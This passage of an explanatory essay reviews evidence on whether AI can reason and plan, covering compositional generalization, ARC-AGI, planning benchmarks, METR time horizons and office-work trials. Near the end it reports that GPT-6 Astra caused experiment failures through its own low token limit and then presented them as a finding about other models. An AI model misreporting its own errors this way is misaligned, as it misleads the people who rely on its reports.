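The phrase "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue green red green, because "wif blicket dax" gives green red green and "kiki" puts the blue from "lug" in front. After 14 examples, each participant answered ten new questions. The network's weights were frozen at this stage, so it could learn the language only from the examples in its input.

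| Correct answers | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| All new instructions | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Instructions with longer answers than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |

The match is close partly because Lake and Baroni deliberately added human-like mistakes to the training answers, at about the rates they had observed in people. The more informative result is that the best version of the network got everything right when it gave its top answer each time instead of a random sample.

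The method also worked on SCAN's new verb, "jump". A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong, while one that had practised with changing word meanings got 0.22% wrong. Both had the same basic design, and neither had symbols built in. This is strong evidence against the view that standard networks can't be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still answer that training had produced a symbol system inside the network, but the network would have learned that system from practice.

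The experiment gives more support to Marcus's claim about distance. On SCAN's longer sequences, the retrained network got every answer wrong. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method succeeds when a new *task* resembles the tasks in training, even if the questions don't resemble the examples. The method helped the network generalize further, but only up to a limit. Their preliminary tests also suggested that systematicity was still a challenge for GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023.

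In a later paper, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network with similar training recombined rules it had inferred from examples. Like people, it also did better when the examples were grouped by rule than when they were mixed.

### The five small kiwis

The same doubt applied to language models. They could solve school arithmetic problems, but such problems are all over the internet, so a model might have been reusing solutions from its training data.

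Marcus had already described a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, which tested sixteen systems that answered questions about short passages. When Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to each passage, the systems' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did something similar with arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 problems from a popular school-level test into templates so they could change the names and numbers but keep the reasoning the same. Most models did somewhat worse on the altered versions. The researchers also added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is $44+58+88=190$, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and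 answered 185.

Such clauses cut one small model's accuracy by about 65 percentage points. Mirzadeh's team concluded that the models were imitating steps from their training data instead of reasoning. But the study did not compare the models with people, who can make the same mistake. Around 1980, French researchers told schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Many of the children answered by adding up the animals.

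The irrelevant clauses had a smaller effect on OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out a few weeks before the study and lost about 17 points. These results describe the models of 2024. Given what current models can do in mathematics, it would be surprising if such clauses still caused them much trouble, although a model that solves hard problems may still be misled by an irrelevant detail.

### How reasoning models learn

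The o1 models were the first widely used reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and does a fixed amount of computation for each one. If it has to answer immediately, it does hardly more computation for a hard question than for an easy one. Writing out steps lets the model do more computation and keep intermediate results.

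Asking a model to show its working already helped a little. The larger gains came from reinforcement learning, the method behind the DQN, with correct answers in place of game points. OpenAI revealed few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in January 2025 with its R1 model:

1. The model tries the same problem several times.
2. A program checks each final answer. In mathematics, it compares the answer with the known one; in programming, it runs the code on test cases.
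3. The computer scores each attempt against the others.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text of better-than-average attempts and less likely to produce the text of worse ones.

If $r_i$ is 1 when attempt $i$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score in the third step is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing, so the useful problems are those it solves only some of the time.

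The method rewards the model for correct answers without telling it how to reason. In DeepSeek's main experiment, the model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. It also began to reason at greater length, recheck its work and try other approaches. The method's weakness is that a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model reasoned soundly or reasoned badly and got lucky.

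### From 0% to 98.5% on ARC

Each of François Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, has its own rule. In one that Vahdati and colleagues reproduce, the grids contain red line segments, and the solver has to draw pale blue diamonds around them so that each segment is its diamond's line of symmetry. The puzzle gives just two examples. In others, the solver has to count objects, continue a pattern or separate a shape from its background.

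Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and the solver has two attempts to get every cell right. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles assume only the core knowledge that children usually have by age four.

Plain language models did terribly, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o, a far larger and more capable model, scoring about 5% in 2024. A plain model writes the answer grid cell by cell, with no chance to propose a rule, test it against the examples and discard it if it fails. Chollet argued that such models fail because they store a vast number of procedures and apply whichever one fits, so they have nothing to apply when a puzzle needs a new one.

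Progress came from systems that did extra training or reasoning on each puzzle before answering. Test-time training briefly retrains a network on the puzzle's examples, often adding rotated or recoloured copies, before it produces an answer. An open-source entry that used this method reached 53.5% in the 2024 ARC Prize, a competition with limited hardware. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation.

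Chollet and colleagues call the general pattern a refinement loop. A system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and uses what went wrong to improve it. A model can do this in words through a long chain of reasoning. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which is set up to reason for longer, used 138,000. Outside software can also add a loop. A program from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

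By then ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, had become the main test. Its puzzles combine several rules, apply a rule differently depending on context, or need many steps that each build on the last. A solver can't easily guess the result without carrying out each step. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists commercial models' scores since June 2026, which have continued to rise.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
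|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7–87.5% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | – | 24.03% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | – | 91.25% |

The best systems are now far above the average individual's 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and close to the expert panels' 100%.

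The competition winners in the table scored lower than the best commercial models of about the same date because entries must run offline on modest hardware, which rules out the largest models. Entries are also tested on a fully private set of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, despite these limits, the foundation announced on 4 December that four teams had scored above 85%, the threshold for the grand prize, led by Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model. The best score a year earlier was 24.03%.

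*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. The entry used an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four small graphics cards. Several copies of the model worked separately on each puzzle, writing and testing short programs to transform the grids. A further stage inspected and revised their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices combined.

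These results make some recent conclusions out of date. GPT-6.2 shows a gap of less than three points between the two tests, whereas in early 2026 Vahdati and colleagues argued that systems of every kind did two to three times worse on the second test than on the first. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining rules.

### Does the reasoning depend on knowledge?

When the best offline score on ARC-AGI-2 was still 24%, Chollet and colleagues wrote that AI could reliably automate a task, with no new science, if the model's training data covered the subject well enough and the task provided feedback that a program could check. They added that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. They also judged that engineering had become the main obstacle to an 85% score on the benchmark, a prediction that held up well.

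The pattern of progress supports them. The largest gains have come in mathematics, programming and ARC puzzles, where computers can check the answers and developers can generate practice material. The winning entry of 2025 needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles, according to Vahdati and colleagues. Gemini's use of ARC's colour code also suggests that the format is well represented in the leading models' training data. If reasoning were independent of knowledge, this preparation should have mattered less.

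The best evidence on the other side comes from systems with almost no prior knowledge. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is a network with only 76,000 parameters and no training before it is given a puzzle. It starts from random settings and searches for the shortest description of the puzzle's examples, because a short description has probably captured the rule. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, more than GPT-4o, which was trained on much of the internet. But it solved only 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

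Case and Danger went further in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, using no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that reproduce the examples. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at about $0.000035 per puzzle. The program does start with some knowledge, because Case and Danger built in pattern detectors for basic concepts such as objects. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter network, a thousand times the size of CompressARC, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard.

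Systems with very little knowledge can solve some unfamiliar puzzles, but none scores close to systems built on large pretrained models. This fits a weaker version of the claim, that knowledge greatly extends what a system can reason about but is not strictly necessary.

The contrast with people is the least convincing part of the argument. Everyone who attempts an ARC puzzle has years of experience with shapes, symmetry and games, yet the average person still fails about two in five of the harder ones. Nobody has tested people who lack that experience, so the human scores don't establish that people can reason without it.

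The condition about feedback is harder to dismiss. A model can check a proposed rule for an ARC puzzle against the examples. Someone deciding whether to change careers or how to interpret an ambiguous law has no comparable check, and high ARC scores are weak evidence of how well a model would reason about such questions. Faisal reports that the foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

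### Mathematics, where answers can be checked

Mathematics meets both of Chollet's conditions, and AI reasoning has advanced the most there. Each year, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six new problems for the world's best school students, who have to write full proofs. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. In July 2026, according to the news agency AFP, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 100%. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores.

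New olympiad problems can't have been in the training data, though decades of similar ones were. FrontierMath, a test run by the research group Epoch AI, uses less familiar problems. Mathematicians wrote them for the test, most remain unpublished, and the hardest set, Tier 4, is at research level. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025. The Chinese publication QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and that Epoch AI now considered Tier 4 saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best models from each other.

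These scores and AI's proofs of long-open conjectures are hard to reconcile with Marcus's view that networks only fill in gaps between known examples. The view can accommodate them if a new proof counts as lying "between" old ones in some very abstract space, but then it no longer predicts which problems a network will fail to solve, as it did for the odd numbers in his 1997 experiment.

### Cause and correlation

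Marcus also argued that deep learning can't inherently tell causation from correlation. Taller children know more words, for example, but making a child taller wouldn't improve their vocabulary. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question: what tends to go with what, what would happen if we changed something, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. Data that answer the first kind may mislead us about the other two.

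Suppose doctors treat 200 patients, half of whom are severely ill, and give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| Recovered | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Overall, patients who took the drug did worse. Yet within each group they did better, because the drug went mainly to people who were less likely to recover anyway. If severity is the only thing that influenced both the doctors' choices and recovery, we can work out what would happen if everyone took the drug by giving each group its true share of the patients:

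$$P(\text{recover}\mid do(\text{drug}))=0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.9=0.70$$

The same calculation without the drug gives 0.60, so the drug helps. Pearl's *do* distinguishes making everyone take the drug from looking at those who did. Justifying this calculation requires knowing, in addition to the numbers, that severity affected who got the drug, and not the reverse.

Early language models were much better at supplying causal knowledge than at using it. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that models could name the cause in a pair of related quantities, such as altitude and temperature, with up to 97% accuracy, well above statistical methods that used only the data. The models could have read the answers, but people also learn most causal facts by being told. The same year, Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested whether models could calculate from causal information, using *CLadder*, a set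 of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions that state the causal relations and the probabilities. GPT-4 got 62% right, where guessing would give 50%, and about 70% when prompted to work through the formal steps.

Those figures are three years old and predate reasoning models. CLadder's questions have definite answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning has since produced large gains on problems of this kind. GPT-4's 62% is therefore not good evidence of a present limit.

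Discovering a causal structure that nobody has described is a different task, because the observations may fit several explanations. Neither a person nor a machine can then choose between them by reasoning about the same data, so they usually have to change something and see what happens. The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 require this on a small scale. The best models now do well at them, though their scores depend heavily on the software around them.

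## Can AI plan many steps ahead?

Planning means working out in advance a sequence of actions that should lead to a goal. It takes reasoning, with the added difficulty that each action changes the situation for the next. In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues criticized game-playing networks such as the DQN for mostly reacting to each screen without comparing possible futures. People compare possible futures, and some animals seem to as well. For instance, scrub jays hiding food take account of the conditions in which they are likely to recover it.

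### Planning in levels

People also limit the number of futures they compare by planning hierarchically, which means settling the main stages first and filling in details later or not at all. For example, a traveler might choose a flight before thinking about buses.

Planning in stages greatly reduces the work. Suppose a journey involves 12 decisions with ten options each. A planner who considers every complete sequence has $10^{12}$ to check. One who splits the journey into three stages of four decisions, and plans each stage separately, has only $3\times10^4$, or 30,000, shorter sequences to check. This reduction depends on the stages being nearly independent. If a late flight would make the traveller miss the last bus, for example, the planner has to go back and reconsider the flight.

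Hassabis and colleagues also wanted AI to make plans that carry over to new places. For example, a plan to reach a room by going through its door works in any building, including one the planner has never entered.

### How AlphaGo looked ahead

AlphaGo, which David Silver and others at DeepMind described in 2016, did compare futures. A typical Go position allows about 250 moves, far too many to follow them all for long. AlphaGo therefore used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one pass at a time:

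1. **Follow.** Starting from the present position, the program moves down the tree, at each point taking the move with the highest score (explained below).
2. **Extend.** When it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, it adds it. A neural network trained on human games gives each possible next move a probability.
3. **Judge.** A second network estimates who will win from there. The program also plays the game out quickly with simple rules and averages the two verdicts.
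4. **Report back.** It adds the verdict to the running average of every move on the path.

After many thousands of passes, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. The score in the first step is

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average evaluation of move $a$ so far, $P$ is the probability the network assigns to it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favors less-tried moves. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has made 100 passes. Move A has had 80 of them, with an average evaluation of 0.55 and a probability of 0.5, so its score is $0.55+0.5\times10/81\approx0.61$. Move B has had 19, with an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3, so its score is $0.50+0.3\times10/20=0.65$. The next pass goes to B because it has been tried less often, even though its average is slightly lower.

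### How MuZero planned without the rules

AlphaGo's programmers gave it the rules of Go, so it always knew which position a move would produce. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and others at DeepMind introduced in 2019, had to learn that part. It used three networks:

1. One turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, $s^0$.
2. Another takes such a list and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next list: $r^{k+1},s^{k+1}=g(s^k,a^{k+1})$.
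3. A third looks at any list and estimates which actions are promising and how well things will turn out.

MuZero then ran much the same search as AlphaGo, but through these lists instead of real positions. It learned by comparing its predictions over five steps with the real rewards, the eventual results and the moves the search had preferred. Unlike Dreamer, which uses its model to practise during training, MuZero also searched before each real move. It matched DeepMind's best earlier program at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and set a record average score across 57 Atari games.

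MuZero still scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, the game the DQN had also failed at. In Atari games, it made 50 passes per move, and each pass can lengthen a line of play by only one action. An action lasts a fifteenth of a second, so the search could look ahead a little over three seconds at most. Beyond that, MuZero relied on the third network's estimates, which are no help until the program has stumbled on a reward. Fetching a key and carrying it back to a door takes much longer than three seconds. A person would plan it as "get the key, then open the door", but MuZero could plan only one short action at a time.

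Each MuZero network also learned a single game over a huge number of moves, and its model kept only what helped predict success at that game. The model's lists of numbers might not contain the information needed for new goals, like those Lake and colleagues invented for Frostbite. MuZero planned with a model but still lacked most of the flexibility Lake and Hassabis had expected models to bring.

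### Stacking blocks, with the names changed

Anyone can give a language model a new goal in a sentence, so these models seemed to offer more general planning. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built *PlanBench* (2022) to test their planning. Its main test problems come from Blocksworld, where a robot hand moves one block at a time and can only lift a block with nothing on top.

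*Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with four blocks. Block 3 sits on block 1, which sits on block 4. Block 2 is on the table. The goal is to have block 2 on block 4 and block 3 on block 1. The shortest plan has eight actions:

1. Lift block 3 off block 1 and put it on the table.
2. Lift block 1 off block 4 and put it on the table.
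3. Pick up block 2 and stack it on block 4.
4. Pick up block 3 and stack it on block 1.

Block 3 starts on block 1, as the goal requires, but the planner has to move it off and put it back later. Always choosing the action whose result looks closest to the goal therefore doesn't work.

The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but changes the words. Lifting one block off another becomes "feast", and putting it down becomes "succumb". This makes the problem no harder for a program that uses only the rules, but a model that relies on having read about stacking blocks can no longer use what it read.

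Early models did badly even without the disguise. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems, though these had at most five blocks and most needed no more than eight actions, according to the same group's *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). In a preliminary trial, 70% of people found a shortest plan. Language models solved at most a few percent of the disguised problems.

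OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did better than earlier models. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved 37.3% when the names were replaced with random strings, a version on which earlier models had scored zero. It solved about 24% of 110 longer problems with up to 20 blocks.

Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 standard problems under each naming scheme, taking about a quarter of a second per problem. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that o1-preview took nearly two minutes per problem on the random-string version. Conventional planners need somebody to write the problem in a formal language first, which is often the hard part.

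The drop from 97.8% to 37.3% is good evidence that o1-preview relied partly on familiar words. In late 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested GPT-5 on a wider set of formal planning problems and found that it did about as well as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the problems still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than in earlier studies. People would probably also do worse on a puzzle about feasting and succumbing, so a lower score on disguised problems doesn't by itself show that a model plans differently from a person.

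### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles. Iman Mirzadeh had also led the study with the five small kiwis, but this time the team increased the puzzles' size step by step instead of making them stranger. The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, it takes at least $2^n-1$ moves.

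Ordinary language models matched or outperformed reasoning models on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and neither kind solved any puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

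Critics soon found a serious mistake in the River Crossing puzzle. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that everyone can cross only if the boat holds at least four people or there are no more than $2k-1$ pairs, where $k$ is the boat's capacity. The Apple team used a three-person boat for the larger groups, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, but the team still counted the models' attempts as failures.

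Models handled solvable versions with more than 100 pairs, but these puzzles are easier than their size suggests. Any solvable crossing with that many pairs has a boat that holds at least four people, so two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can repeat until everyone is across.

Alex Lawsen also objected that writing out every move of a large Tower of Hanoi would exceed the models' output limits. When he instead asked for a short program to print the moves, models wrote correct programs for 15 disks. But the program is in many textbooks, so writing it requires little planning. The output limit also doesn't explain the failures on smaller towers. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a retest in which performance still collapsed even though no answer was cut short. Letting the model make one move at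 a time and see the result did not delay the collapse.

A more ordinary explanation is that small errors accumulate. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a simple model in which each move is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, so a solution of $L$ moves is entirely right with probability $p^L$.

| Disks | Moves | All correct at 99% per move | All correct at 99.9% per move |
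|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model with a constant, fairly small error rate would therefore appear to reach a limit. Shojaee and colleagues' results support this reading for the Tower of Hanoi, because the models did no better when the researchers gave them the solution method. A model that has the method no longer needs to plan and only has to carry out the moves accurately.

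Accumulating errors can't explain every failure, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could usually solve a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes 11. That crossing is solvable and short, so neither objection applies. The Tower of Hanoi is far more common in books and on the internet, and familiarity probably made the difference, as it did in Blocksworld. The study still showed that reasoning models in early 2025 carried out long routines unreliably and could fail at short but unfamiliar plans, but it did not establish a permanent limit.

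### Measuring plans in hours of human work

Counting moves says little about planning if the moves are repetitive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its *time horizon* for a model is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
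2. A model attempts each task six times, with tools for writing and running code.
3. METR fits a curve to the results that relates the chance of success to the human time, then reads off where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. With $\beta$ at 0.8, an illustrative value, the formula gives it a 77% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on one of 137 minutes and 27% on one of eight hours.

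These are averages over very uneven results. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon is measured by how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster. For long tasks, METR wants work whose parts depend on each other, such as fixing a program in which each repair reveals the next fault, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

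METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress later sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra writes that in January she guessed the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous version.

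That 12-hour figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved nearly every task in the test. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

Independent analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost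 equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Despite these doubts, current models can carry out long chains of dependent steps in software, where tests show whether the program works. That is a large change from 2017. Models now also plan in levels, at least in words. A coding agent given a big job will often list subtasks, work through them and revise the list when something fails.

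### Shops, long games and office work

METR's tasks have clearer instructions and a more definite test of success than most jobs. Its researchers have found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

Early trials in less tidy settings produced some strange failures. In 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But in its worst run, the model finished with less than $500. Every model had runs that failed, often after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered.

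The same year, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the video game Pokémon Blue after about 800 hours of play. According to Google's report on the model, it had trouble reading the screen, so the software around it supplied information from the game's memory as text. When the model's record of past play grew very long, it tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans.

These models are now old, but recent ones still struggle with ordinary office work. Epoch AI tested six leading models on jobs its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them as it would an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks. It had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because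 Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. When Epoch repeated the test in November with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, no model met the standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own update that month, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to judge. The staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

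In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) estimates the difference. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026 for tasks on which the best models succeed 80% of the time. In OpenAI's data on work inside the company, the horizon was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. A shorter horizon for this work is believable, but the ratio is unreliable. The 26.7 hours come from a general index of ability, not from a METR measurement, and any impossible requests in the internal data would count as failures however well a model planned.

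### Bad plans or something else?

An AI can fail at a planning task for reasons other than bad planning. The Pokémon player needed help with perception before its planning mattered. But Agima, the model that pictured its moves, failed in Sokoban mostly because it chose badly.

Recovering from mistakes seems to matter more than memory in long trials. A model can attend to only so much text at once, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a Vending-Bench run failed and when the model's memory filled up. In its founding paper, METR attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The success rate $p^L$ no longer applies to a planner that notices and corrects its errors, because one wrong step doesn't ruin everything after it.

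Models also do very well in some unfamiliar settings that give quick feedback. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3's games, according to Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Office work differs from games and software mainly in how unclear the goal is. Designers have no automatic test for whether a graphic is cluttered, and Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one even with many examples of Epoch's style to copy. One of GPT-6 Astra's failures is harder to explain by an unclear goal. While running a small experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities and didn't trace them back to its own earlier decision about the limit.

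Epoch's scores mix these two kinds of failure. Giving the models the grading requirements in advance would help to separate them. The main difficulty would be knowing what people want if the scores then rose close to 100%, or planning and checking the work if they stayed near 65%.

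## Can AI learn a new game as quickly as a person?

Planning depends on knowing what each action will do, and a person playing an unfamiliar video game has to learn this during play. People usually do so within minutes. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* used the Atari game Frostbite to show how far machines were from doing the same in 2016, and called the comparison the Frostbite Challenge.

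### The Frostbite Challenge

In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping across ice floes that drift left and right. Only white floes add a piece to the igloo, not blue ones. Fish are worth extra points, while the water, snow geese and polar bears are deadly. Once the igloo is complete, the player has to get inside before time runs out.

The professional tester practised for about two hours and then averaged 4,335 points. The DQN played for about 924 hours, or 38 days without a break, and averaged 328 points, under 10% of the tester's score. A later version that replayed its most informative experiences more often reached 83% of the tester's score, and one that also had a more efficient network design reached 96%.

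But these versions still learned slowly. Lake and colleagues read the following figures from the published learning curve of the 83% version:

| Hours of play | Share of the professional's score |
|---|---|
| None (random play) | 1.5% |
| 2 | under 3.5% |
| 116 | 19% |
| 231 | 46% |
| 924 | 83% |

After the same two hours that the professional had, the network was barely better than random.

Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, then tried the game themselves. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Ullman scored 3,520 points after about five minutes of practice and 7,810 after fifteen. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after five minutes and 6,710 after no more than twenty. Both men's later scores were above the professional's average.

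This was an informal test of two people who hoped for a particular result, and it compared one game by each of them with the professional's average over about 30 games. They had also seen a video, which the network had not. Still, the difference between minutes and hundreds of hours is too large for any of this to explain.

Frostbite's scoring also gave the network help that people probably don't need. The game awards points for every white floe, which leads a learner that tries only to score points towards building the igloo. If points came only at the end of a level, the DQN would have had to build an entire igloo by accident before it learned anything.

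Lake's team thought that people learn quickly because they work out what the objects are, how they interact and what the player is supposed to do. Someone who knows all that can also use it for other purposes, so the paper lists new goals for a Frostbite player, including these:

- Get the lowest possible score.
- Get as close as possible to 100 points, or 1,000, without going over.
- Beat a friend, but only just, so as not to embarrass them.
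- Stay alive as long as possible, or die as quickly as possible.
- Finish each level at the last moment before time runs out.
- Touch every ice floe once and only once.
- Teach a friend to play as efficiently as possible.

Knowing that water is deadly is equally useful to a player whether the goal is to stay alive or to die quickly. The DQN could not reuse its estimates of points in this way. Nobody tested the list of goals in an experiment, though, and a competent player might need some practice at the harder ones.

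### What people bring to a new game

People learn new games quickly partly because of what they already know. A player who sees a ladder, a key and a locked door can guess most of the rules before touching the controls. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much such guesses help. They made a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies, fetches a key and opens a door to reach a princess. They had online workers play it without telling them the goal.

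People finished the ordinary version in about two minutes on average. The researchers then changed its appearance without changing how it worked:

- When plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures, players took about four minutes.
- When the pictures were misleading, with dangerous things drawn as attractive ones, they took about six.
- When the researchers removed all these visual cues together, so that players couldn't easily see what was an object, where they could walk or which things were of the same kind, they took more than 20.

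The most useful knowledge was very general. Players did worse when they couldn't rely on there being distinct objects, or on things that look alike behaving alike, than when they couldn't recognise a ladder. A reinforcement-learning network that Dubey's team trained on the same games did about equally well on most versions, because it started without knowledge of what things like ladders are for. It did worse when identical things looked different, because image networks also rely on similar patterns having similar meanings.

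These results support the objection that the DQN and the professional had unequal experience. A difference remains, though, because even 20 minutes is far less play than the networks of that time needed for similar games. Players of the hardest version also kept some advantages, such as knowing that a game has a goal and that it's worth trying things to find it.

### Two hours of Atari

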